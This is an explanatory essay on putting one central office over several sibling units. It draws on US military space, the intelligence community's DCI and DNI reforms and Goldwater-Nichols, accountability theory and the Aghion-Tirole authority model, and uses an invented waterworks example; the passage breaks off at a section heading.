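# Centralising oversight in one office: control of sibling units and accountability

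## What changes when one office is put over several units

Centralising oversight means giving one senior official, with a staff, authority over several units that used to run side by side. Governments often try it after a disaster, when an inquiry finds that several agencies each dealt with only part of the problem. Companies do the same with their departments. The appeal is having a single person to contact and to blame. It is less clear that centralising oversight reduces misconduct, because the people in the new office also have limited knowledge and their own interests.

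US military space shows how hard it can be to define "one person in charge". "Before, I had one person that ran everything," a senior defence official told Sandra Erwin of the trade publication SpaceNews in early 2019. "Now I have at least four." Erwin's article, *After the reorganization, who's really in charge of military space?*, identifies the one person as General John Raymond, who held two posts. He ran Air Force Space Command, which organised, trained and equipped the space forces, and he led the joint space component under US Strategic Command, which used them. A planned reform would separate the two jobs. Operations would go to a new US Space Command, which President Trump had ordered in a memorandum of December 2018 (reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands* (2018)). Training and equipment would go to a new Space Force, whose civilian under secretary, chief of staff and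 vice chief would bring the number of leaders to four, counting the head of Space Command.

The awkward part is that the reformers wanted the opposite. The White House and Congress had complained that no single person or agency was responsible for military space. In GAO's *Defense Space Acquisitions* (2016) the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 60 organisations with a stake in buying space systems, eleven of them with oversight duties. Many of the officials and experts it interviewed said that no one seemed to be in charge. ("Many", in GAO's usage, means six to ten people, so this is informed testimony and not a survey.)

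One official thought a single general ran everything, while others had thought a few years earlier that nobody did. Both can be right, because the answer depends on what the person is supposed to be in charge of. Raymond trained and commanded forces, whereas GAO was asking who decides which satellites to buy and when, and responsibility for those decisions was scattered. GAO had already found that fragmented leadership contributed to a ten-year gap between the delivery of GPS satellites and that of the equipment people needed to use them.

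Four months after Erwin's article, when Raymond was in line for several of the new jobs at once, former Pentagon space official Doug Loverro raised a different concern. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that asking one individual to do three jobs was "setting it up for failure". Raymond led both the Space Force and Space Command until August 2020, when another general took over the command, according to the U.S. Space Force. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Pentagon was dividing space acquisition among nine portfolio executives.

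### Control, oversight and accountability

Some confusion about central offices arises because people use different terms almost interchangeably. *Sibling units* are units at the same level of an organisation that do related work and, before a reform, do not answer to one another. The *central office* is the single official, with staff, who receives authority over them. *Control* is the ability to change what a unit does, before or while it does it. *Oversight* is watching and judging a unit's conduct, with some means to correct it.

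In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) treats accountability as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor is an official or agency obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office, and sometimes a superior or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from bad publicity to a fine or forced resignation. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. An audit office that exposes waste usually has to leave further action to parliament, which can press the minister, who can press the head of the agency.

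Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates giving an account from volunteering information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. An agency can publish everything it does without anyone in particular having to read it, question it or act on it.

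He also separates accountability from control, which matters a great deal for central offices. By control he means "having power over" someone through orders, money or rules, whether before or after the event. (The definition above is narrower and covers only steering that happens in time to change the outcome.) Accountability comes mostly afterwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes the same point about forums that monitor an actor in real time, where the explaining and judging still come later. For example, Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer in court to allegations of nepotism when it was too late to change what she had done in office.

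Bovens cites the political scientist Arthur Lupia, for whom a principal's ability to control an agent is enough to make that agent accountable. By Lupia's definition, putting a commander over three units immediately makes the units accountable. By Bovens's definition, the reform gives the commander control, but the units are accountable to the commander only if they must also explain themselves, and someone still has to question the commander. Bovens's definition is more useful here because it allows for a reform that increases control while reducing accountability.

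### The principal-agent problem

Suppose a city has three waterworks, Riverside, Wellfield and Hilltop, which draw on a river, a set of wells and a reservoir. Each has a manager who earns a bonus for the volume of water delivered, and an on-site checker who tests every batch and can close a valve before the water enters the mains. Tests take time, so a manager who has fallen behind has a reason to skip them. One summer contaminated water gets through, and the city council learns of it from the hospital. In response, the council appoints a water director over all three works.

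The council's difficulty with its managers is a standard one. *Agency Theory (2005)*, an essay in the Annual Review of Sociology, describes an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, who delegates the work. The council wants safe water. The Riverside manager mostly wants that too, but he also wants his bonus, and he knows whether anyone ran Tuesday's test, while the council does not.

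Trouble starts only when an agent wants something different from the council and also knows more than it does. If the council could see everything, the manager's bonus would hardly matter, because he could not skip a test without losing his job. The council could also leave him alone with his private knowledge if he wanted exactly what it wants.

This problem remains after a director is appointed, because the director is a principal to the three managers but an agent of the council, which now has to wonder what the director knows and wants. Bovens describes democratic government as a long chain from voters through parliament and ministers to civil servants, in which everyone between the two ends is both principal and agent, and both forum and actor. For example, the Pentagon official with "overall supervision" of policy for space warfighting works under the authority of an under secretary,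 according to the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Space Policy*.

Adding a director lengthens the chain of accountability but can still improve oversight. The director has time and technical staff that a council of part-time politicians lacks, so the gap in knowledge between unit managers and their overseer may shrink. The gap in aims may also shrink if the director isn't paid by volume. Outsiders who face a dozen officials often cannot work out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. With a single director, the council at least has one identifiable person to hold to account.

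Another reason to centralise is that sibling units can each act sensibly and still leave a gap between them, as when GPS satellites arrived years before the user equipment. *Oversight vs Insight*, a 2026 essay by writers who rose from a weapons programme office to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, makes this case for the Pentagon's new portfolio managers, who report directly to the deputy secretary. No single service has the authority or the incentive to find the best answer for all of them on a shared problem such as unmanned systems, but someone above the services might.

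### Commanders, coordinators and inspectors

People speak of putting someone "over" the units as if that were one thing. It covers at least three quite different jobs.

A *commander* has line authority, the right to give the units orders. The clearest model is the American combatant commander, who leads a joint force such as Space Command. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*), the commander may direct and reorganise the subordinate commands, has a say in who leads them and may suspend any officer assigned to the command. The commander can also set procedures for how subordinate commanders communicate with the rest of the Department of Defense on matters within the commander's authority. A commander who thinks this authority is insufficient must promptly tell the Secretary of Defense.

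A *coordinator* can get the units to talk but has no power to make them agree. Under the same part of the Code, the Secretary of Defense may assign the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, to oversee the combatant commands, but this "does not confer any command authority". Military space has also had coordinators. In 2003 the Pentagon gave the Secretary of the Air Force a role meant to unify space leadership. GAO reports that the role proved ineffective, partly because it lacked authority and partly because there were so many parties to coordinate. In 2015 the same official received a new title, Principal DOD Space Advisor, and the power to review every service's space budget, but could not cut off anyone's money. One observer told Inside GNSS, in *GAO Watchdog Report*, that the office had influence and could make recommendations.

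Persuasion may still work in some cases despite that record. A Pentagon official who commented on *Oversight vs Insight* said his own work on common technical standards had a fair chance of success because his colleagues in the services already see the merit and mostly need someone to bring them together. If he is right, a coordinator can succeed where the units want roughly the same thing and each is waiting for the others to move, but will struggle where a unit has something to lose. At the waterworks, a coordinating director could get the three managers to share test results during a drought, but she could not make Riverside close for a week.

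An *inspector* or *regulator* can examine the work and may be able to stop it, but cannot direct it. Bovens observes that most inspectorates and audit offices stand outside the hierarchy of the bodies they watch and have few powers to force compliance; much of their influence comes from the minister or parliament they report to. A regulator with a veto has more power. An inspector at Riverside could close the valve on a bad batch and keep it closed, but would have to leave the repair to the manager. She could have done little about the GPS gap beyond reporting that the user equipment was late.

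The inspector has some distance from the decisions, which the commander lacks. *Oversight vs Insight* describes what happens when an executive tells a programme manager how to run the programme instead of asking why he did something a certain way. The decision becomes the executive's, the manager stops feeling responsible for it, and when the programme struggles, each quietly blames the other. This account is based on experience, not measurement, but its logic is hard to dispute, and it implies that a commander who judges a unit's failure may well be judging the result of her own order.

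Many real offices mix these roles, and their titles are a poor guide to the powers they hold. The Director of National Intelligence, whom Congress set over the American intelligence agencies in 2004, falls somewhere between a coordinator and a commander. The Pentagon's new manager for unmanned systems has a commander's authority over budgets and contracts, and also has authority over technical standards and test decisions that looks more like an inspector's.

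### When oversight gets stronger and when it only moves

A central office strengthens oversight if it makes someone more likely to notice harmful conduct and stop it, and if someone outside the office can still punish a failure. It only moves the problem up a level if the office has the same blind spots or conflicts of interest that the units had.

Counting disasters before and after the reform doesn't reliably show its effect, because serious failures are rare, reforms overlap, and a quiet decade may be luck. GAO said it was too early to judge the space adviser, who had been in the job for less than a year. Erwin reports that the Center for Naval Analyses warned that nobody could know, before trying it, whether any design for a Space Force would bring the expected benefits. In 2019, GAO asked whether the leadership changes might themselves cause more fragmentation. Assessing the reform therefore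 requires looking at who would see a given failure, how soon, and with what power to act.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in, and a practical way to change the result. Without these, approval is largely a formality, and we learn little from the presence of a named reviewer or, in this case, a named director.

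Suppose the three managers between them skip 100 tests in a year. The checkers on site notice 50 of these, and because they stand next to the valve they stop 45 of the batches. The new director moves all the checking to headquarters, where her staff can compare records across the three works. They notice 80. But they have to reach a manager by telephone, and half the time the water has already gone, so they stop 40. The director can truthfully tell the council that her office catches far more than the old checkers did, while more bad water reaches the city. (The numbers are made up; the point is that noticing and stopping can move in opposite directions.)

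The condition about outsiders can fail on its own. A director might stop 70 of the 100 bad batches but also insist that the managers speak to the council only through her. Fewer people fall ill in an ordinary year, but the council is less likely to find out when the director herself gets something wrong. It would be a mistake to average these two results into a single score.

*Oversight vs Insight* objects that success depends on execution and personalities and "not the org chart". This is partly true, since a timid director with every legal power will stop very little. But GAO lists insufficient authority among the reasons the 2003 space role failed, and even a forceful director cannot move money without the power to do so. A forceful personality does not remove a bad incentive either. If the council bases the director's own bonus on the volume of water that all three works deliver, she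 has the same reason to look away that the Riverside manager had. If she also learns about skipped tests only from the managers' monthly reports, she will know even less than that manager did about what happened on Tuesday, and the council will probably hear about the next contamination from the hospital again.

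## The powers a central office needs

The law that creates a central office usually gives its head a broad duty, such as leading the agencies or making sure they work together. Whether the head can carry out that duty, especially when a unit's manager disagrees, depends on narrower powers. The six most important are choosing and removing the people who run the units, controlling money, moving staff, setting tasks, demanding information, and stopping work.

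### How units resist

In the waterworks example, suppose the council still appoints the three managers and the new director may only comment on the candidates. The Riverside manager can agree with her at every meeting and then do what the councillor who appointed him prefers. To remove him, she has to ask the council to dismiss its own appointee and so admit that it chose badly.

The director needs control of money, because otherwise her priorities may go unfunded. If she orders Riverside to buy better testing equipment, its manager can accept the order and then report each December that the budget did not cover it. She needs the power both to write the budget and to approve payments during the year. Writing the budget lets her include the testing equipment, and approving payments lets her stop Riverside from spending that money on pumps.

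If she cannot move staff, Hilltop can keep three idle chemists while Riverside has none. The managers can also undermine her office by lending it their weakest people, or nobody at all. This happened to the staff who tried to manage the American intelligence agencies before 2004. In *Managing IC Resources Before and After IRTPA*, Caryn Wagner (2024) recalls that the agencies were supposed to lend people to that staff but left many posts empty. The office had too few people, and especially too few who understood the programmes whose budgets it was reviewing. Wagner ran most of that staff in 2004 and later became the first chief financial officer of the national intelligence budget.

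If the director has no power to set tasks, her requests compete with others, and the managers will get to them after finishing their own work. They can usually say truthfully that they are busy. A missing right to information is harder to notice, because the managers choose what goes into the monthly report and she does not know what to ask for.

The power to stop work matters most when harm comes quickly. If the director has to appeal to the council before anyone closes a valve, the Riverside manager can get his way just by prolonging the argument until the water reaches the mains.

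These powers can partly substitute for one another. A director who can dismiss a manager will rarely need to cite a rule about sharing chemists, and one who can withhold next month's money can slowly shut down a project. But neither power lets the director stop a batch tonight.

### The Director of Central Intelligence

For more than half a century, the nominal leader of American intelligence lacked most of these powers. The *Director of Central Intelligence* (DCI) was the president's main adviser on intelligence, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the leader of all the other intelligence agencies. The director had full authority only over the CIA. Gordon Lederman explains in *Restructuring the Intelligence Community* that the CIA belonged to no department, so the director did not have to share control of it with a cabinet secretary. The other agencies belonged to departments.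 The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, were part of the Defense Department.

By 1996 the Defense Department's agencies had 85% of the country's intelligence money and staff, according to *The Organizational Arrangements for the Intelligence Community*, a chapter from a government commission's report. At the start of each budget cycle the Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), decided how much of the defence budget would go to national intelligence. The DCI then divided up that amount.

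The DCI's influence shrank further once Congress had voted the money. The law required agencies to get his agreement before they moved funds to a new purpose, but nobody enforced it. The commission found that if an agency spent national intelligence money on its own department's needs, he could only complain to the president or Congress. Lederman adds that the DCI could not slow the flow of money to an agency that ignored his directives, and that he often did not know where unspent money was. He could move funds or people out of a department's agency only if the department's secretary agreed, and he could not move them out of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) at all. The Secretary of Defense had to ask for the DCI's agreement on who should lead the largest defence agencies, but could recommend someone to the president without it, as long as he mentioned the DCI's objection.

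The DCI was also *dual-hatted*, meaning that one person held two posts. He was supposed to divide money fairly among the agencies while running one of them, the CIA. The commission reported that other agencies tended to see his decisions as biased, which gave them a further reason to resist. Holding both posts also weakened his position with the CIA itself. Wagner describes CIA officials using their direct line to him to lobby against budget changes that his own community staff had proposed, and they could defeat almost any change they disliked.

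Commissions and committees saw the problem early, and the 1996 commission counted more than 26 proposals over forty years to strengthen the DCI. It considered separating him from the CIA but decided against it, because much of what influence he had came from running the agency's operations and bringing the results to the president. A director without an agency might be fairer but would probably be weaker. The commission also declined to put the big defence agencies under him, because they were essential to the military in wartime and depended on the Defense Department for people and logistics.

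The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* records some observers' complaint that Directors of Central Intelligence (DCIs) failed to use the powers they had, particularly when they disagreed with the Secretary of Defense. Any such failure is hard to separate from the office's legal weakness, because a director who expects to lose a fight with the Secretary has good reason not to start one. Most DCIs also spent the bulk of their time advising the president and running the CIA.

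### The 2004 intelligence reform act

The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended the stalemate. In July 2004 the commission that had investigated them recommended a new head of intelligence who would not run the CIA. Congress agreed, and in December it passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act created the *Director of National Intelligence* (DNI) to lead the agencies and advise the president, and a separate CIA director who reports to the DNI.

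Congress fought mainly over money. The Senate's bill would have let the new director move funds and staff without the departments' consent. It would also have made the total intelligence budget public, which the commission wanted so that Congress could pay the money straight to the director. The White House and the House of Representatives opposed publication, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld worried that the new director would take power from his department. The compromise kept the money flowing through the departments but required the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that releases funds to departments, to release intelligence funds at the DNI's "exclusive direction". This idea came from John Schuhart, a member of Wagner's staff.

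The DNI can withhold money from an agency that ignores his priorities, which no DCI could do. He also makes the final decision on the budget proposal for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most intelligence work beyond the military's tactical needs. His legal duty is to "develop and determine" that budget, whereas the DCI's duty under the old law was to "facilitate" it. The programme came to $78.1 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

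The DNI has much less freedom once the year has started. The US Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* (2018) allows him to move money to a more urgent intelligence activity if the Office of Management and Budget approves and he has consulted the department concerned. Consultation replaced the old veto only for small sums, which in a single year must total less than $150 million from any department or agency and less than 5% of its money under the programme.

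The lower of the two limits applies. For agencies with up to $3 billion, that is 5% of the agency's money, or $50 million for an agency with $1 billion. Above $3 billion, the director can take no more than $150 million, so his maximum share shrinks as the agency grows, to 1.5% at $10 billion. He needs the department head's agreement to exceed the limits or end a purchasing programme, so the department head keeps the old veto over any transfer large enough to hurt the agency.

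The rules on moving staff are similar. The DNI may move staff between agencies for up to two years, with the budget office's approval and under procedures he works out with the department heads. He may also transfer up to 100 people to a new intelligence centre in the first year after he sets it up. The DCI could move people for only one year, and only if nobody affected objected.

The Secretary of Defense can no longer send the president a candidate for head of the National Security Agency over the objection of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), though each may argue their case to the president in person. The DNI also sets priorities for collecting and analysing intelligence and settles conflicts between agencies over them. By law he has access to all national intelligence unless the president or another law restricts it. He alone approves each stage of a major purchase, except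 in defence programmes, where he and the Secretary of Defense must agree or ask the president to decide.

Section 1018 also affected how much the directors could use these powers. It required the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the DNI "respects and does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of other departments. A department head who disliked an instruction could cite the section. The Congressional Research Service noted that no president had issued the guidelines by the end of 2011. Some people took this as a sign that the directors had used their powers without alarming the departments, but it could equally mean that they had not used them very forcefully.

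### How directors fared with their new powers

The second DNI, Michael McConnell, complained in 2007 that he had line authority only over the CIA, because the other agencies belonged to departments run by other people. That same year he conceded that the 2004 act had strengthened his position considerably and that the intelligence leadership had never fully explained the new powers to the agencies. Members of the House intelligence committee were disappointed that he had not been more directive. In 2008 President George W. Bush revised Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order assigning intelligence responsibilities. McConnell had started the revision to give the agencies the missing guidance.

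A central office may be unable to exercise even a power that seems clear, as a dispute in 2009 showed. By custom, the CIA's station chief, its senior officer in a foreign country, also represented the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) there. Dennis Blair, the third DNI, claimed the right to choose someone from another agency. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, resisted, although he nominally reported to Blair, and the White House sided with the CIA.

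Blair had a respectable legal case. The US Code gives the DNI oversight of relations with foreign intelligence services, and under the 2004 act the CIA director coordinates those relations under the DNI's direction. But the DNI acts "under the direction of the President", and the president disagreed with Blair. The CIA still had its long relationship with the White House and its covert operations, so the 1996 commission's fear about a director without an agency looks justified. Blair resigned in May 2010, which some observers took as evidence that the job was unworkable.

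Congress added to the DNI's powers that October. He may now end a major purchase whose costs have grown out of control, unless Congress receives a justification for keeping it. He may also conduct an *accountability review* of an agency or its staff after a failure. If the review leads him to recommend dismissals, he sends the recommendation to the head of the agency, who may refuse it but must then explain the refusal to the congressional intelligence committees. This gives an outside forum reasons to examine. But it is much weaker than the power to remove people, and it is particularly awkward if the head of the agency caused the failure.

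Budgets were also difficult, because after 2001 the FBI and the new Department of Homeland Security mattered far more to counterterrorism, but most of the intelligence money was in the Defense Department. Wagner recalls that her office once moved some of it, on paper, from Defense to an FBI intelligence project. In the final budget, the project got its increase but the FBI's total had not changed. The extra money had come out of the FBI's law-enforcement work, which nobody had intended and which displeased the bureau.

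James Clapper, who succeeded Blair and served for more than six years, got further. He arranged to review the FBI's budget before it became final, and he moved some defence money to civilian agencies during the year. When the congressional subcommittees that fund defence noticed, they refused to support any more transfers. The departments had allies in Congress whose own influence depended on keeping the money where it was. A director who wants to control spending may have to overcome congressional subcommittees as well as the units.

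### The Goldwater-Nichols Act

The reformers of 2004 took as their model the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which gave the commanders of joint forces real authority over troops from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Problems in three operations, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*, had persuaded Congress to pass the act.

In 1980 the United States tried to rescue 53 hostages in Iran. The units trained separately and first met at Desert One, a desert landing site, with four commanders, incompatible radios and no agreed plan. Too few helicopters arrived in working order, and the mission was called off. One of the helicopters then hit a transport aircraft, and eight servicemen died. The case only partly supports the reformers, because a better chain of command would not have repaired the helicopters.

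The invasion of Grenada in 1983 succeeded, but Army units could not talk to the Navy ships that were supposed to support them. One officer reportedly used a calling card and a civilian pay phone to ask his headquarters in North Carolina for help. Navy aircraft hit an Army brigade headquarters by mistake and wounded 17 soldiers.

The clearest case came the same month in Beirut, where a bomb at a Marine barracks killed 241 servicemen. US European Command was formally in charge. It had noticed the danger and tried to improve security for the forces in Lebanon, but it lacked the power to do enough because the Marines there answered in practice to the Navy. "We could advise, of course, but no more," the command's deputy commander said of antiterrorism training. An investigation found 31 units in Beirut that reported directly to the Pentagon.

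Before 1986 each service had its own headquarters inside a joint command, and officers there often put orders from their service chiefs in Washington ahead of the joint commander's. Each chief ran his own service and also sat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, where he was supposed to advise the president on what was best for all the services. In effect any service could veto the advice. The Goldwater-Nichols Act took the service chiefs out of the chain of command for operations, which now runs from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the commanders. It also made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the principal military adviser and required officers to work with other services before they could reach the top ranks. Opponents in the Navy and Marine Corps believed it would badly damage the services' ability to fight, and the bill passed committee by one vote.

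The table compares a joint (or "combatant") commander under Title 10 of the U.S. Code with the DNI.

| Power | Combatant commander | Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and removing unit heads | Has a say in who leads subordinate commands; may suspend any officer assigned to the command | Must agree to candidates for several top posts; may recommend dismissals after a review, which the agency head can refuse |
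| Money | Little; the services pay for, train and equip the forces | Decides the national intelligence budget and directs the release of funds; can move only small sums during the year |
| Moving staff | May reorganise the forces assigned to the command | May move people for up to two years, with budget-office approval and under procedures agreed with departments |
| Setting tasks | Gives orders to all assigned forces | Sets priorities and settles conflicts, but shares tasking of defence agencies with the Secretary of Defense |
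| Demanding information | Sets rules for how subordinate commanders communicate with the rest of the department | Has access to all national intelligence, unless the president or another law limits it |
| Stopping work | Can order a halt | Can withhold money and block some purchases; has no line authority to halt operations outside the CIA |
| Who settles disputes with the units | The Secretary of Defense | The president |

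The DNI has more power over money than most combatant commanders, although the usual complaint is that he has too little. Apart from US Special Operations Command, which has its own budget, combatant commanders mostly use what the services have bought. They can manage without control of the budget because they can tell the forces what to do at short notice.

However, the arrangement can slow the response to urgent needs. Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in 2006, complained in his memoirs that the many layers between his office and commanders in the field delayed urgently needed equipment. He had to bypass the Pentagon's normal procedures to get mine-resistant vehicles to the troops. The services were more interested in preparing for future conventional wars, and the commanders fighting the current ones did not control purchasing.

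The bottom row probably explains more than the others. The military services all belong to one department, so a single secretary can quickly settle a dispute between a commander and a service chief. The intelligence agencies are spread across several departments, and only the president, who has many other duties, has authority over all of them. In the 2004 act, Congress copied the aims and career rules of Goldwater-Nichols, but it could not easily create an equivalent of the Secretary of Defense without taking the agencies out of their departments.

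### How much the 1986 act explains

Goldwater-Nichols has an excellent reputation. Its supporters cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition quickly drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that nobody was accusing the services of fighting one another and that the act had helped. Lederman, who wrote a history of the act, says going back to the old system is essentially inconceivable.

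The victory is weaker evidence than it looks. The coalition had more than five months to move its forces and prepare, fought mostly over open desert, and had far better aircraft and training than Iraq. The American services had also received large budget increases in the early 1980s. A badly organised force with those advantages might have won too, perhaps with more accidents. Powell was also not a neutral witness, since the act had strengthened his office.

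Later wars went worse under the same command structure. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service noted that one question behind a new round of reform was why 15 years and nearly $1.6 trillion in Iraq and Afghanistan had produced so few lasting political results. Winning and losing seem to depend on too many other things, including the enemy and the political aim, to be good evidence about a chain of command. Anyone who credits the act with the victory of 1991 would also have to explain why it does not share the blame for Afghanistan.

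A better test is whether the particular faults of 1983 came back. Admiral Leighton Smith, who helped set up six joint task forces while on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, reported that commanders of the 1991 relief operation for Kurds in northern Iraq knew exactly whom they worked for, and that officials in Washington did not telephone the commander or his subordinates with their own instructions. Such calls had been the problem in Beirut. An easy opponent does not explain the improvement, because Grenada was also an easy opponent and the services still could not talk to each other there.

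Smith's account is only one officer's testimony, and after three embarrassments in four years the services might have fixed some of these faults without the act. Even so, the act probably made it much clearer who gave the orders.

It is less clear which part of the act produced the benefit. Lederman particularly credits the promotion rule. Ambitious officers previously had little reason to leave their own service. Once they needed joint experience to become generals or admirals, the best of them competed for posts on the joint staffs, where they learned to see problems from more than one service's point of view. If he is right, some of the benefit came from changed career incentives rather than from line authority, and a coordinator without that authority could copy that part. The 2004 act tries to do so by requiring the DNI to make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion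 to certain posts. It also requires that people who work for the DNI be promoted at least as often as colleagues who stay in their home agencies.

Critics of the 1986 act have mostly complained about its side effects. Some think it pushed joint service so far that officers learn too little about their own branch. Others say it did not stop wasteful spending or the growth of headquarters staffs. General John Shalikashvili, who succeeded Powell, argued in the 1990s that operations such as those in Bosnia and Haiti also needed the State Department, the Justice Department and others. Combatant commanders cannot give orders to those departments, so the government has to rely on coordination to get their help.

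### What a coordinator can still do

Defenders of the DNI argue that an official with modest powers can bring agencies together if they see him as fair. Wagner thinks the split from the CIA made the DNI an honest broker, which the DCI could never be. She also says the office's knowledge of the civilian agencies' programmes improved dramatically, even though it struggled to change their budgets. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer and Senate intelligence staff member, told WYSO in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) that the agencies had made important advances in sharing information since 2001, although the process was imperfect.

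The best evidence for the defenders comes from several former DNIs. According to Wagner, they felt they had more influence over the military's separate tactical intelligence budget, which the law only lets them discuss, than over the civilian agencies' share of the national budget, which the law tells them to determine. If influence depended only on legal powers, they would have had more over the civilian agencies' share.

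Part of the explanation is that in 2007 McConnell and Gates gave the senior intelligence official in the Defense Department a second post under the DNI, so that the same person took part in both sets of decisions. Under Clapper the two offices began to issue joint guidance to programme managers. The DCI had also been dual-hatted, but he had to judge between his own agency and its competitors. The defence official's two posts linked a powerful department to the central office, and the DNI remained free to disagree with him.

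The National Counterterrorism Center, which the 2004 act placed under the DNI, relies on similar influence. It draws up government-wide counterterrorism plans but cannot order departments to carry them out. However, its director can advise the president on the departments' counterterrorism budgets. Lederman expected this to give officials a reason to cooperate even though they did not have to obey.

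These accounts come mostly from people who built the system or worked in it, and the congressional intelligence committees have judged how well the agencies cooperate by general impression rather than by measuring it. The pattern is still believable. An agency loses relatively little by sharing information and often gets something back. Giving up money is a straightforward loss, and the DNI had only limited influence over it. Wagner concludes that the office had used its budget powers about as fully as it could without a new law or specific direction from the White House.

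An office that works by persuasion also needs staff who know the agencies' business well enough to argue with them. In August 2025 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut her office sharply. She called the office bloated and politicised. Reports differ on the size of the cut. TRT World's *Gabbard mass culls US intel office workforce by 40%* reported a 40% reduction and a saving of more than $700 million a year, while MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* put the planned reduction at nearly 50%. Gokmen (2026), in *Trump administration removes over 50 staff from top US intelligence agency*, cited a target of about 1,300 people, down from about 2,000, a cut of 35%.

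Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national-security background, took over as acting director in June 2026 and continued the cuts. The office lost about 200 people between 1 June and early July, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, and was by then little more than half its former size. The counterterrorism centre was largely unaffected. The National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views in joint assessments, lost about 20 people, including the senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. On 28 July Pulte claimed a 30% staff reduction and said a fifth round of dismissals was under way (DiMolfetta 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

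A central office can be small without being weak, but its duties have to match its size. Cash recalls that the office was originally meant to be very small, and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, has proposed limiting it to 650 full-time employees. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also accepted that it could be responsibly reduced, though they objected to an acting director making large cuts without consulting Congress. A team of 650 could probably run meetings and settle priorities, but it would have a harder time checking the budgets of 18 agencies whose own experts know far more about them.

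Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*. By November he was trying to get some of the staff back. Lynch (2026), in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*, cites an NBC News report that he was focusing on people who had been on loan from the agencies and had since returned to them. The cuts did not change the director's legal powers, but Clayton now has to borrow the staff who help him use those powers from the agencies he oversees.

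## What the central office gets to know

A director who can dismiss managers and withhold money still has to know when to use those powers. Suppose the Riverside manager proposes to replace a pump this year and leave the filters until next year. The water director has the right to refuse, but if she has never looked at the filters, she has no better plan to offer and will probably approve the proposal.

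*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this situation that separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will usually let his choice stand, which gives him real authority.

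### How the model works

The model has a superior and a subordinate, here the central office and a unit. They can carry out one of several projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. Some would turn out so badly that neither wants to choose at random. The unit investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *e*. The office also investigates, and succeeds with probability *E*. Either may learn nothing, and a better chance of success takes more effort.

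If the office knows, it picks the project it likes best. If only the unit knows, the unit recommends its own favourite and the office approves it. If neither knows, nothing gets done. The unit therefore decides in practice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the chance that the office knows and *e* is the chance that the unit knows.

Suppose the Riverside manager has a 90% chance of knowing which repairs matter most, and a director who watches only Riverside has a 60% chance. The manager decides when he knows and she doesn't, which is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. Then the council also puts her in charge of Wellfield, Hilltop and two works bought from a neighbouring town. If she divides the same attention evenly among the five, and her chance of knowing falls in proportion, it drops to 12% at each. Every manager now decides 0.88 × 0.9 = 79% of the time, although the director has more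 power on paper.

| How the director works | Her chance of knowing about a given works | Manager decides in practice | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one works | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Watches five with the same attention | 12% | 79% | 9% |
| Watches five with twice the staff | 24% | 68% | 8% |
| Watches five, and half of what she must learn is the same everywhere | 36% | 58% | 6% |

More staff would help, but she would need five times as many to match the first row. The last row shows the effect of shared monitoring. If she spends half her effort on things that are true of every works, such as how the testing equipment fails, she has to learn them only once. That gives her 30 percentage points at all five, and she splits the other 30 among them. Putting all the test records in one format would help her in this way.

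The even split is also an assumption. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior may give all her attention to a few subordinates and none to the others. If the director keeps watching only Riverside, its manager still decides 36% of the time and the other four decide 90% of the time. The average is again 79%, but a problem at Hilltop could go on for years.

In the model, the office approves projects it doesn't understand because the unit's favourite is always at least slightly better for the office than doing nothing. An overseer of dangerous work can't count on that. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project would do the superior real harm. Even an ignorant superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. That gives the director some power she would otherwise lack, but only if she can check the evidence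 and doesn't have to take the manager's word for it.

The council could measure the director's real authority by counting how often she overrules her managers, but Aghion and Tirole warn that the count needs correcting because managers won't propose what they expect her to refuse. A director who never overrules anyone may be uninformed, or her managers may be afraid of her.

### Why close control can leave everyone knowing less

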